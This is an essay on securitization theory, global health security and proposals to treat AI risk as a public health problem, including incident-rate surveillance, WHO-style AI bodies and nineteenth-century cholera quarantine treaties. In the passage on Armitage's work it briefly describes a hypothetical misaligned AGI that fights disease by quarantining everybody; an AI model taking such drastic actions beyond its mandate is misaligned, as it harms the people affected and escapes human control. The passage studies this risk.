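# The securitization of global health and what it implies for public health framings of AI risk

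## What does it mean to turn a health problem, or AI, into a security issue?

Since the 1990s, governments and international bodies have increasingly presented epidemics as threats to security as well as to health. Scholars of international relations call this securitization, which means presenting an issue to an audience as an existential threat so that measures outside the normal rules become acceptable. In health, it produced a policy approach called global health security, which organises international health work around detecting and containing outbreaks that could cross borders. The critical literature on this approach is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some people who worry about AI want governments to treat its dangers as a public health problem, and hope this will make the politics calmer than treating them as a national security problem would.

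On 30 May 2023, prominent AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a well-known one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. A reader can take this as a call for either a health or a security response, since pandemics suggest health ministries and nuclear war suggests the military. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions only nuclear war. Further down, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, drew lessons from both: COVID-19 showed that institutions should exist before the danger arrives, and nuclear war showed that countries can cooperate. One might expect roughly the opposite, with cooperation associated with health and advance preparation with security.

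### The parts of a securitization

Securitization theory comes from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School, after a peace research institute there. In the years before the book, many of their colleagues wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies to include poverty, human rights and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver doubted that this always helped those subjects. He argued that the word "security" keeps its military associations, so using it leads people to think in terms of threat and defence and gives the state a leading role.

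Wæver started from the idea in philosophy of language that some utterances are actions. For example, people marry by saying "I do" and name ships by announcing the name. Wæver treated calling something a "security" issue as an action too. An official who does so claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger.

Suppose a fictional disease, Tarn fever, breaks out in a small country. The health minister tells parliament that the fever will destroy the nation within a year, and asks for power to seal the border, detain the sick without a court order and keep the case numbers secret. The minister is the speaker, or "securitizing actor". The fever is the threat. The nation is the referent object, meaning whatever the speaker presents as needing protection from the threat. Parliament is the audience, and the sealed border, the detentions and the secrecy are the emergency measures.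 If parliament refuses, the minister has made only a "securitizing move". The securitization is complete when parliament accepts the minister's account and lets the government act outside the normal rules.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a guide to the theory, explains that the 1998 book sorts issues into non-political, political and securitized. If village doctors treat Tarn fever and no politician notices, the fever is a non-political issue. If the minister asks for money for clinics and the opposition disputes the sum, it is political. Only the request for exceptional powers makes it a securitized issue, taking it "beyond the established rules of the game", in the book's phrase.

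Which measures make sense depends on the referent object, the thing said to be under threat. If the minister had named the hill villagers as the ones in danger, sealing the national border would have done nothing for them. The book describes five sectors in which people make security claims (military, political, economic, societal and environmental). Health is not one of them, so writers on disease have had to work out what a pathogen threatens. *The oversecuritization of global health* (Wenham, 2019) shows that the answer has changed from one disease to the next. For HIV/AIDS it was armies with high infection rates and the states that relied on them. For pandemic influenza it was the world's population, Western populations in particular, along with trade and travel. For Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, concern for newborn children was prominent. *Framing of Health as a Security Issue* (2017),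 a chapter from the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, makes a simpler distinction between security for individuals, who need access to care, and security for states, which want to keep disease out.

The theory does not depend on whether Tarn fever really is so dangerous. Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010) quotes a passage in which the theory's originators declined to "peek behind" a security claim and judge the threat. Calling a disease or AI securitized describes how people have handled it, and the danger may be as great as they think, though readers easily mistake the description for scepticism. Speakers cannot simply invent a threat, however. Wenham cites research on HIV/AIDS by Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton, who found that an audience would accept the claim only if some real risk lay beneath it.

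The audience's role is the least settled part of the theory. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it one. The 1998 book made success depend on the audience accepting the claim. Floyd drops that condition and holds that a securitization exists when the relevant actor changes its behaviour and justifies the change by the threat. This test is probably easier to use in historical work, because a researcher can look up whether a ministry changed its conduct, but few audiences leave a record of when they were convinced. Floyd's version also raises the question of who gains, which the original does not. Sometimes the actions match the words and the referent object benefits, but in other cases little follows except that the speaker keeps a budget or a reason to exist.

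The 2023 statement on AI has only some of these parts. It has speakers, a threat and, since the harm is extinction, a referent object in humanity, but it has no definite audience and no emergency measure. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion". In the theory's terms this is politicization, since emergency treatment closes discussion down. The speakers are also unusual because several of them run the companies that build the technology, whereas a minister who warns of an invader or a fever is warning of something that came from elsewhere.

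Humanity is a common referent object in this field. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed twenty-five texts from United States agencies, technical organisations and news media. The technical organisations mostly portrayed AI as a potential threat to humanity as a whole. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are wary of this framing, even though it sounds more generous than defending one nation, because somebody has to decide what humanity is and which measures would protect it. They fear that the result could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Their objection concerns who would hold the power, and leaves open whether the danger is real.

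### The way back to ordinary politics

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. Buzan and colleagues generally preferred it because, as Floyd summarises their reasons, securitization weakens democracy, closes debate, and leads to conflict and the "security dilemma", in which one state's precautions look like aggression to its neighbours, who take precautions of their own until everyone is less safe. Tarn fever could lead to something similar. The neighbouring country, seeing a sealed border and no case numbers, might assume the worst, seal its own border and stop publishing its numbers too. Doctors on both sides would then lose the information they need.

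Wæver pointed out that power holders can take charge of an issue by claiming it is a matter of security, and that those who administer the political order can easily use it for their own ends. The People's Health Movement worries that a securitized problem draws attention and funds away from others that may be deadlier.

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) generally favors handling issues through ordinary politics, but it accepts that a state facing an implacable aggressor may have no choice but to securitize, and that security language has tactical appeal for a neglected subject such as the environment. Floyd goes further and denies that securitization is wrong as a rule. On this view, suspending ordinary procedure is the greatest moral loss only for someone who ranks democratic decision-making above every other value. Someone who cares most about reducing human misery could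 accept the suspension if it benefits people at large and not just those in power.

Floyd's second objection bears more directly on proposals to calm an issue down. Under President Clinton, American officials spoke of the environment as a matter of national security. Under George W. Bush they stopped, and the issues, instead of returning to ordinary debate, all but vanished from the administration's agenda. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, finds four patterns in the case studies:

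- people stop describing an issue as a security matter while the larger conflict still looms in the background;
- another threat takes its place;
- the parties resolve the original danger, and normal political debate takes over;
- the issue falls silent, along with the people it concerns.

Hansen illustrates the last pattern with Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone after its civil war, where women who had fought did not get the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received. A health campaigner might reasonably fear the same outcome, since many diseases have been neglected when they did not cause alarm.

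Hansen also notes that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats. For example, a minister who declares the nation safe from Tarn fever is still discussing the nation's survival. Desecuritizing an issue seems to require another way of talking about it, which is part of why a health vocabulary appeals to people who dislike the security one.

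*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) describes a different route, riskification, which treats an issue as a lasting risk to be managed and reduced rather than a threat to be defeated. A threat would cause harm directly and calls for defence, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make later harm possible and calls for precaution.

In practice, treating a problem as a threat permits different measures than treating it as a risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, associate threats with secrecy and unconstrained action, and risks with safety margins and stronger governance. Ordinary politics, unlike both, trades one good against another. But a risk has no obvious end, and Hobson and Corry warn that once governments include distant risks in security policy, exceptional measures may spread further and last longer than anyone intended.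 It therefore matters a great deal whether the people managing a risk stay within the normal rules, and calling something a risk does not guarantee that they will.

### Language, powers, soldiers and stockpiles

International health has its own formal alarm, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare one under the International Health Regulations (IHR). These are the binding rules on reporting and responding to the international spread of disease, which WHO's member states revised in 2005 and amended in 2024.

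We can infer little from an alarm of this sort about what any government will do next. Discussions of health security often conflate four possible government actions. In the case of Tarn fever, the minister may call the fever a threat to the nation, which is security language. Parliament may let the police detain patients without a court order, which is an emergency power. The army may run the clinics. The government may also buy the region's whole supply of the only useful drug and stockpile it for its own citizens, which is a form of national self-protection. Any one of these can occur without the others, and the 1998 theory is mainly about the move from security language to emergency powers.

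Attempts to turn a problem into a security issue often fail. According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), an article on global climate politics, apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly supported the routine management of risk. Floyd found that the Clinton administrations spoke of the environment as a security issue but did not follow through with security practice, and concluded that the administration itself benefited most. In health, Wenham collected examples of people presenting maternal health, counterfeit medicines, salty food and even Brexit as threats to health security, and judged that none of these had achieved security status by 2019. Wenham worries that audiences who have heard too many such claims will fail to respond when a catastrophic outbreak comes.

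Wenham traces military contributions to public health back to the eighteenth century, mainly in medical research, disease surveillance and disaster relief. In Wenham's account, foreign armies only later began to deploy against outbreaks. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the United States sent 3,000 military personnel to Liberia, and Wenham reports a broad perception that the various militaries were pivotal in ending the outbreak. They came after governments and international bodies had failed to manage it, which suggests that a shortage of civilian capacity drew them in at least as much as the language used to describe the outbreak did. In response to Zika, by contrast, President Dilma Rousseff's government in Brazil spoke of a "war on the mosquito" while deploying 60 per cent of the armed forces as a first option rather than a last resort. Wenham thinks the language helped to justify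 the deployment.

National self-protection depends least on security language. Rushton, whom the People's Health Movement quotes, found that health security in practice centred on "securing states against the ingress of disease". A health ministry can pursue that aim by stockpiling vaccine from its ordinary budget, after an ordinary vote, and describe the purchase as care for patients. Security language can also send resources abroad. In September 2014 the United Nations Security Council described Ebola as a threat to international peace and security, and the People's Health Movement, which criticises such language, concedes that this kind of claim increased the amount and speed of aid to the affected countries. It attributes the response to fear that the disease would reach Western societies, which may well be right, but the aid still went to West Africa.

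A health framing of AI would change the first of the four things directly, and the other three only so far as they depend on the first. A government that hoards because it answers to its own voters, or calls in the army because nobody else has the trucks, could keep doing so while using the language of public health.

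## What do people propose when they call AI risk a public health problem?

A public health framing of AI risk uses the concepts, methods or institutions of public health to describe AI harms or plan their governance. The proposals have little else in common. Some lawyers want to settle disputes about AI rules with ideas from health policy. Some statisticians want to track AI accidents the way epidemiologists track disease, and some researchers see WHO as a partial model for an international AI body. Some doctors want their profession to campaign about advanced AI as doctors once did about nuclear weapons. Only some of these proposals would make the politics of AI calmer, and their proponents seldom give that as their reason.

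### Ideas borrowed from health policy

Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, recommend four ideas to people who write AI rules. One is harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure that prevents some harm can be better than an ideal one that nobody can carry out. The usual example is providing clean needles to people who inject drugs. Wagner and colleagues apply harm reduction to the choice between statutes and "soft law", standards that an industry follows without being legally required to. A statute has to define what it covers, and AI changes so fast that a narrow definition may be out of date soon after the statute passes, while a broad one leaves companies unsure whether the law applies to them. They would therefore start with soft law.

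Wagner, Doerr and Schmit accept that voluntary standards are weak because nobody can enforce them, but argue that governments can attach rewards and penalties to standards that others write. American regulators already rely on the accreditation standards of the Joint Commission, a private body, when they oversee hospitals. This seems a good answer, although the legislature still has to pass the law that gives the standard its force.

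They also recommend studying the social determinants of health, which are conditions such as income, housing and discrimination that make people healthier or sicker. Suppose a program for assigning hospital staff saves money but treats one racial group worse. A regulator may not know how to weigh the savings against the harm. Public health researchers have measured how discrimination affects health, so they can at least describe the harm in terms that can be compared with the savings.

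Public health ethics is meant for conflicts between one person's interests and everyone's. American privacy rules rely heavily on individual consent, which comes from the ethics of doctors and patients and works poorly for data about millions of people. WHO's 2017 guidance on disease surveillance instead balances the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance, and the three authors think AI regulators could do the same. The last idea is One Health, which treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. The authors use it to warn against separate AI rules for each sector, because work on problems such as drug-resistant infections needs combined data from hospitals, farms and vets.

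None of these proposals is about emergencies, and an ordinary parliamentary committee could handle most of them. They are not necessarily mild, though, because officials also use public health ethics to justify quarantine, a clear case of the common good overriding someone's freedom. Few rule-writers had adopted these proposals by 2024. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit cite a review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI that identified 78 themes, of which five concerned health and none concerned public health.

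### Counting incidents against use

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and it lists injury to people's health first among those harms. The AI Incident Database, which is crowdsourced, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The totals keep rising, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous.

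Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why that does not follow. A count of incidents depends on how often the systems cause harm each time someone uses them, on how much people use them, and on how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Epidemiologists know the problem well, since a rise in recorded cases can come from more infection or from more testing. The relation is a simple product:

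recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

A fictional chatbot, Medley, sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines. In its first year, people have 10 million conversations with it and a database records 100 incidents, or 10 per million conversations. In its second year, incidents double to 200 but conversations triple to 30 million, so the rate falls by a third to about 6.7 per million. A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had doubled even as the company truthfully reported that each conversation had become safer. Nobody could check the company's claim without knowing the number of conversations, which is the denominator of the rate.

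Dividing recorded incidents by use assumes that the database captured the same share of the harm in both years. Recorded incidents doubled while use tripled, which would mean the product became safer if that assumption held. But if journalists had lost interest in Medley and the database captured only half as large a share in the second year, the true harm per conversation would have risen by a third, because 2 ÷ (3 × ½) = 4/3.

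Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a real case much like Medley's in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users came to them for support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025. They then estimated the real totals using OpenAI's published figures on its users and models and estimates of how many people used each service. They estimated that there were about 4 million of these support conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. Bad responses therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while conversations tripled, so the share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60 per cent to about a third.

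They class this as "Mitigating", their term for a harm that is falling per use while use grows, but stress that total harm still rose. The classification is fairly weak, since when they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, "Mitigating" had a probability of 58.6 per cent and "Escalating" 9.8 per cent, and in the remaining cases the data supported no classification. They also had to assume that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' chatbots, including the character-based ones popular with teenagers.

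Abraham and colleagues had better data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to declare their mileage each year. This let the authors check how much one can learn from the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. They sorted each month into one of six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence;
- rare occurrence;
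- rapid expansion, with no effective controls;
- endemic and unmitigated, a steady high level;
- endemic and mitigated;
- rare and mitigated.

The phases from news reports matched those from official collision records in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the trend was too uncertain to rule out chance. The paper concludes that no formula can find the phase from news reports alone, and that panels of experts should declare it using the data and their knowledge of the industry. The phase would then guide the response. A rare harm might need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one would justify investigations, audits and compulsory reporting.

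A critic might object that diagnosing a risk is of little use where nobody can act on it, and the second case that Abraham and colleagues study, deepfakes, supports this objection. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, Uber suspended its autonomous driving, and regulators knew which company to contact. The makers of deepfake software, however, had already let anonymous users copy it thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake risk fell markedly after TikTok adopted a policy in August 2020, whereas later government declarations and laws had no effect or seemed to make things worse. They reply that phases help only when combined with knowing who can intervene, which often means the platforms. I put limited weight on the details because they had no measure of how much people used deepfake tools, and instead used the number of "stars" that programmers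 had given eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The labels also leave room for judgement. The six-phase rules put recent deepfakes under "endemic and mitigated", but the paper labels them "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. Two panels could reasonably disagree about the label, and the choice would affect what governments did next. The public may not notice how much depends on judgement. When the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", *The Guardian* ran a story four days later that called the post a study.

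Deliberate attacks are even harder to track. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not disclose their activity and that failed attacks go unreported. Their method also could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, which are among the harms that governments most readily treat as security matters. The surveillance proposals therefore work best for everyday harms that the military was unlikely to handle anyway.

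### International bodies with WHO as a model

The IHR oblige countries to tell WHO about outbreaks that could spread, and some people want a similar arrangement for AI. An international group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge produced the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese institutes drafted. The group drew on how countries govern nuclear safety, climate change, trade, transport and health. From health it took the reporting of outbreaks, the tracing of their sources across borders and a coordinated response. For AI, this would mean a United Nations network through which countries and companies share information about dangerous capabilities and incidents, receive early warnings, and act together when a danger spreads. The group adds that countries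 cannot simply copy an existing institution, because AI's effects reach more areas and are harder to delimit.

It also proposes that states be able to suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money and technology, and halt dangerous deployments when they identify a potential catastrophe. A body modeled partly on WHO could therefore gain considerable emergency powers. Whether using them would be securitization in Buzan and colleagues' sense depends on whether states wrote the powers and their limits into the rules beforehand or claimed them during a crisis.

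An American official might object that the proposal serves China, because the group condemns export controls and "technological blockades" and wants countries to share algorithms, computing power and data more widely. The group argues that no country can contain AI's dangers alone, and that dividing the world into blocs cuts off the information everyone needs to spot them. That may be true, but it probably won't persuade an official who thinks the danger is a rival having the technology.

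*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, reaches a similar conclusion through economics. A public good, such as the eradication of a disease, is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be shut out of. Such goods tend to be scarce because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit. A company that spends heavily on making AI safe bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors and the public.

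Disease control is also what economists call a "weakest link" problem. An outbreak can start anywhere and cross borders, so surveillance has to reach everywhere. A rich country therefore gains by paying for laboratories in a poor one. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that unsafe AI development could pose the same problem. If so, even a selfish government has a reason to help other countries monitor their AI systems.

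The paper raises several objections to its own framing and answers some better than others. One is that if AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. The paper replies that rules for nuclear power and aviation began nationally and spread later, and that AI rules could do the same while each level of government keeps specific duties. This reply seems right, and accepting it does little to weaken the framing.

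A harder objection is that research that makes an AI system safer often makes it more capable too, so a state may refuse to share it with a rival. The authors propose sharing the parts that can be separated from capability advances, such as incident response procedures, tests, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms. But they count alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, among the parts that are hard to separate. The comparison with freely shared medical knowledge therefore fails for the research that many people worried about extinction care about most.

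Poorer countries may also suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as many suspected limits on carbon emissions would. Blomquist and colleagues propose technical help and a real say in the rules, and they cite the principle in climate law that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". They also report a criticism from the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines that describing a shortage as a market failure draws attention away from unequal access.

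### Doctors who call advanced AI a threat to health

After the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, James Hodge and other public health lawyers wrote a commentary for Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute. They treated very different dangers as matters of public health and safety, from medical misdiagnosis and a chatbot that gave dieting advice on an eating disorder helpline to human extinction, and hoped international agreements would address them. In the same year, Federspiel and colleagues argued in *BMJ Global Health* that AI threatens health through manipulation, weapons and the loss of work, and could threaten human existence if it learned to improve itself. They supported a moratorium on self-improving general AI and asked doctors to campaign for safe AI. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) also started from existential risk, and asked the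 global health community to help govern AI with particular attention to vulnerable people.

The most developed version comes from Richard Armitage, a British GP. In *Artificial general intelligence*, a short article for other GPs, Armitage (2025) argued that doctors have the credibility to warn the public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. In a longer article that September, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025) distinguishes misuse, where people employ AGI to do harm, from misalignment, where AGI pursues its goals in ways that harm people. He traces each danger to an effect on health. Disinformation could lead people to refuse vaccines, cyberattacks could disable hospitals, and mass unemployment would damage health, as unemployment is known to do. One of his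 examples of misalignment is an AGI that fights infectious disease by quarantining everybody, which illustrates that health can also be a reason for extreme measures.

Armitage wants health professionals to form a coalition like International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Its members had described what a nuclear war would do to human bodies and worked with colleagues on both sides of the Cold War. A similar coalition could study AI's effects on health, explain technical risks to politicians and the public, and press for regulation.

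Armitage answers the fair question of what doctors know about AGI by saying that they would work with AI researchers and contribute public trust, experience in explaining risks, and professional networks that cross borders. More awkwardly, the proposal has several parts of a securitizing move. It names a threat to survival, makes humanity the referent object, and relies on speakers whom audiences tend to believe. It stays within ordinary politics because its requests are for research, guidelines, advocacy and regulation. If a government took up the warning and ignored the requests, the doctors would have helped to justify an emergency response they had not asked for.

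Other health professionals start with harms that have already happened. In *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, published in February 2026, the epidemiologist Jay Varma wrote that extinction was improbable, though not impossible, and that the more immediate worry was the effect of companion chatbots on mental health and suicide. A 2025 California law requires operators to disclose that these chatbots are not human and to adopt procedures for users who mention suicide, and it gives people a right to sue. Varma welcomed the law but doubted it would work. A lonely teenager may become attached to a chatbot despite the disclosure, and a company can escape some of its duties to minors by not asking how old its users are. Varma compared the situation with Instagram, whose owner was in court over harm to teenagers almost sixteen years after the app came out.

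The same article discusses proposals to keep AI from helping someone design a pathogen, including vetting and monitoring the users of biological AI models, restricting access to dangerous genetic data, and having a person check orders for synthetic DNA. These are much closer to security measures than the chatbot law is. One epidemiologist wrote about both dangers in terms of public health but discussed consumer protection for one and controlled access for the other, so the choice of measures seems to have depended more on the kind of danger than on the public health label.

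### Why a health framing might keep AI in ordinary politics

Few of these authors set out to keep AI out of emergency politics. Blomquist and colleagues come closest when they note that a national security framing can attract attention and money but may narrow the range of risks people consider and make international cooperation harder. Still, one can build a good case from the proposals that public health offers the alternative vocabulary desecuritization seems to need. In that vocabulary, a danger can be deadly and still be a matter for routine work.

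Emergency powers are most persuasive when disaster is close and the normal rules look too slow. Public health officials try to act well before that point. If regulators attach audits or reporting duties to the early phases that Abraham and colleagues describe, legislators can debate the details and change them later, and fewer problems will reach a minister as a crisis. This approach is close to what Corry calls riskification. It also partly answers Hobson and Corry's worry that risks never end, because the rate of a harm can fall, and a panel can move that harm to "rare and mitigated" and relax the measures.

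Epidemiologists, unlike generals, usually ask which people in a population are being harmed and how often, a question that doesn't require an enemy. Their findings may lead to help for teenagers or for patients whom an algorithm has overlooked, groups that a policy of defending the state could easily miss. And if an accident in a rival's laboratory could hurt everyone, a government has a selfish reason to want the rival's safety work to succeed, whereas in an arms race it would be glad to see the rival fall behind.

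The argument from open data is perhaps the strongest, because it depends on the method itself rather than on anyone's goodwill. To calculate a rate of harm, somebody has to divide the number of harms by the amount of use. Journalists, courts and hospitals learn about the harms, while the companies have the data on use. A government that classified either number would spoil its own statistics, much as the two countries in the Tarn fever example could no longer track the disease once they stopped publishing their cases. A ministry that really adopted the health approach would therefore have a practical reason to resist secrecy.

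Measuring the harm from AI currently depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the harm from chatbots only because OpenAI had released figures about suicidal users. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used service. The few laws that require reports of AI incidents do not cover most uses.

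## Whom did the first international health rules protect?

The duty to report outbreaks, which some people would like to copy for AI, grew out of nineteenth-century disputes over quarantine. Between 1851 and 1938, governments held fourteen International Sanitary Conferences, mostly to agree on what a port could do with a ship that might be carrying cholera, plague or yellow fever. The treaties they eventually signed were the forerunners of the IHR. Several scholars argue that these treaties protected Europe and its trade to the detriment of other people, and that international health rules still have this bias. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the second is much harder to show.

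### Four decades without a treaty

Cholera spreads mainly through water contaminated with faeces and, untreated, can kill within a day. *Pandemics and the politics of difference* (Huber, 2020) describes how cholera travelled from India along busy trade routes from 1817 and struck Europe hard in the epidemic of 1826–37. European ports responded with quarantine, which they already used against plague. A ship that came from an infected port, or had cholera on board, had to wait before anyone could land.

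The system failed to stop cholera, cost merchants a great deal, and was easy to abuse. White (2020), in *Historical linkages epidemic threat economic risk and xenophobia*, notes that quarantines were an effective way to impose tariffs and fight trade wars "under the guise of public health". According to Fidler (2001), in *The globalization of public health*, the merchants urged their governments to take international action. Laxer rules at home would not have helped them much, because if one port shortened its quarantine alone, other ports might treat its ships as suspect.

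France convened the first conference in Paris in 1851. Its president hoped to render "important services to the trade and shipping of the Mediterranean" while safeguarding health, according to *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy*, an article from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Scientists gave long speeches about what caused cholera, and the meeting lasted almost six months without producing an agreement that most governments would accept. In 1859 the organisers invited only diplomats, to avoid more such speeches, but achieved little more.

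Contagionists thought cholera passed from place to place with travellers or goods, while anticontagionists thought it arose from local conditions such as foul air. The dispute mattered a great deal to the diplomats because quarantine was pointless if foul air caused cholera. If travellers carried it, ports had to stop ships, and Britain stood to lose heavily because of its trade with India. *Adrien Proust*, an article about a French doctor who attended many of the later conferences, recounts that Britain and Austria took the anticontagionist view in 1851 and added that cholera affected only people who were already poor and ill.

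New evidence did not settle the matter quickly. On an expedition that began in Egypt in 1883, the German bacteriologist Robert Koch isolated the bacterium that causes cholera, and in 1885 he was a German delegate at the conference in Rome. The British delegates blocked any discussion of the cause of the disease. Huber writes that Britain prevented bacteriological research in India altogether, but this is probably too strong, since Koch finished his own work in Calcutta. France and Germany, still bitter after their war of 1870–71, disagreed openly in Rome, but both hoped to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more", and Britain withdrew from the debates.

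The deadlock ended in Venice in 1892, largely because of advances in bacteriology. If doctors could test for a bacterium and kill it with steam, a port no longer had to hold everyone for weeks. According to *The past and present of pandemic management*, delegates saw tests, steam sterilisation and medical inspection as ways to cut back quarantine and keep commerce moving. The convention was also narrow, covering only cholera and concentrating on the Suez Canal. Britain could probably accept it without conceding the scientific argument, because it let well-equipped steamships pass through the canal without stopping.

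A second convention followed in Dresden in 1893. *Progress in Medicine*, an 1894 medical report, lists its terms. A country had to notify the others of a cluster of cholera cases, but not of isolated cases. Ports could land and isolate the sick, and keep the other passengers under surveillance for up to five days. Soiled linen had to be disinfected, but ordinary merchandise did not.

### Pilgrims and steamships

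European governments seemed willing to accept controls further east that they found too costly for their own ports. In 1865, cholera killed around 15,000 pilgrims to Mecca, and the same epidemic reached Europe. Pilgrims had once travelled by caravan and sailing ship, which took so long that the journey worked as a "natural quarantine", but steamships brought them home much faster.

The 1866 Constantinople conference made the pilgrimage central to the debate. Many Western delegates supported a compulsory fifteen-day quarantine for pilgrims, despite protests from Muslim delegates. Since Britain had blocked any serious intervention in India, the conferences placed the controls on Ottoman and Egyptian territory instead. Quarantine stations opened along the Red Sea, the Black Sea and the Mediterranean coast at Izmir. Proust supplied some of the reasoning for this approach. *In Search of a Lost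 Father* explains that he saw the countries where an epidemic began to spread as a barrier protecting Europe, and thought quarantine worked well near the starting point but could do harm if it came too late.

Foreigners held most seats on the Ottoman Health Council, which was in charge of many of the measures, and an international board in Egypt supervised the canal traffic and the pilgrim stations. The Ottoman Empire and Egypt were to pay most of the bill. At the conferences, European delegates hardly treated Ottoman, Egyptian and Persian delegates as equals. Mirza Malkom Khan, a Persian diplomat, told the 1866 meeting that if he had trouble following its arguments, the others should remember that he came "from the centre of Asia", and that being lenient with him would only heighten their superiority. After the 1894 conference, an Ottoman delegate who had sat through it in silence told a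 British colleague that he had been boiling inside at the way it legislated for an independent empire.

The Egyptian board opened its station at al-Tur, in the Gulf of Suez, in 1877. According to Huber, pilgrims came ashore, undressed, gave up their clothes and luggage for disinfection, washed, and put on a sterilised shirt. Staff sorted them into the healthy and the ill. During an epidemic, a train then took them to guarded sections behind three-metre wire fences. Each section had a hundred six-person tents, and nobody could leave until fifteen days after the last case of cholera, so one new case could restart the count for hundreds of healthy people.

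The planners had designed al-Tur for up to 6,000 pilgrims, but in 1893 it held more than 12,000, with five more ships on the way. Pilgrims had to pay for their own detention, and they complained, with good reason, about the food, the brackish water and the shortage of tents. The camp was meant to stop a waterborne disease, but in 1891 a doctor, Justin Karlinski, counted more than two million germs per cubic centimetre in its drinking water. The Egyptian army had already put down a revolt there in the year the camp opened. By 1900 Armand Ruffer, the president of the board, thought the arrangements were fairly satisfactory, partly because the pilgrims were "so to speak, in our power" and, in his view, their time was of little importance. He was more critical of the "gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice and elsewhere" who ordered the disinfection of thousands of people.

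European passengers on large steamships had a very different experience of the same canal. Under the 1892 convention, a ship with a doctor and a disinfecting stove could go through "in quarantine" as long as nobody on board touched the shore. Military patrols guarded the banks, and the ship telegraphed every port it planned to visit. If cholera did appear, a station near Suez with room for fifty passengers could screen people quickly. Medical checks on board applied mostly to the crew and third-class passengers.

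The medical case for controls at al-Tur was sound enough. Pilgrims had died in great numbers, they travelled in crowded ships, and some carried cholera home. But that case doesn't explain why the conferences exempted warships, whose crews could catch cholera as easily as pilgrims. British and French officials also had non-medical reasons to watch pilgrims, because they connected the pilgrimage with pan-Islamic and anti-colonial politics.

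The referent object, which in securitization theory is the thing to be protected, was much smaller than the rhetoric suggested. An English doctor wrote in 1875 that cholera concerned "the whole human race", yet the conferences aimed to keep it out of Europe without holding up trade, and made no attempt to eradicate it. This closely matches Hobson and Corry's fear that particular interests may be presented as humanity's. The theory's other main element, the emergency measure, is harder to find, because coercion at Al-Tur was evidently routine. It was a permanent institution with a budget and a laboratory, and its staff detained people under rules that doctors and diplomats had negotiated over decades.

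### From the conventions to the 1969 regulations

Governments kept revising the treaties for half a century. In 1903 they replaced the four conventions of the 1890s with one, which they updated in 1912 and 1926. They also set up permanent offices, including one in Paris in 1907 and the Health Organisation of the League of Nations in 1923. The Suez Canal remained a special concern. A League commission toured the region in 1922, and *Notes and Comments* (1922), a notice of its report, still took for granted a "sanitary barrier" around Suez. The notice criticized the 1912 convention for being influenced as much by commercial considerations as by public health.

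Egypt eventually regained control of its own ports. According to Wikipedia's *International Sanitary Conferences*, the French government called the last conference, in 1938, at Egypt's urging, and almost fifty countries took part. The conference agreed to transfer the work of the international quarantine board to the Egyptian government.

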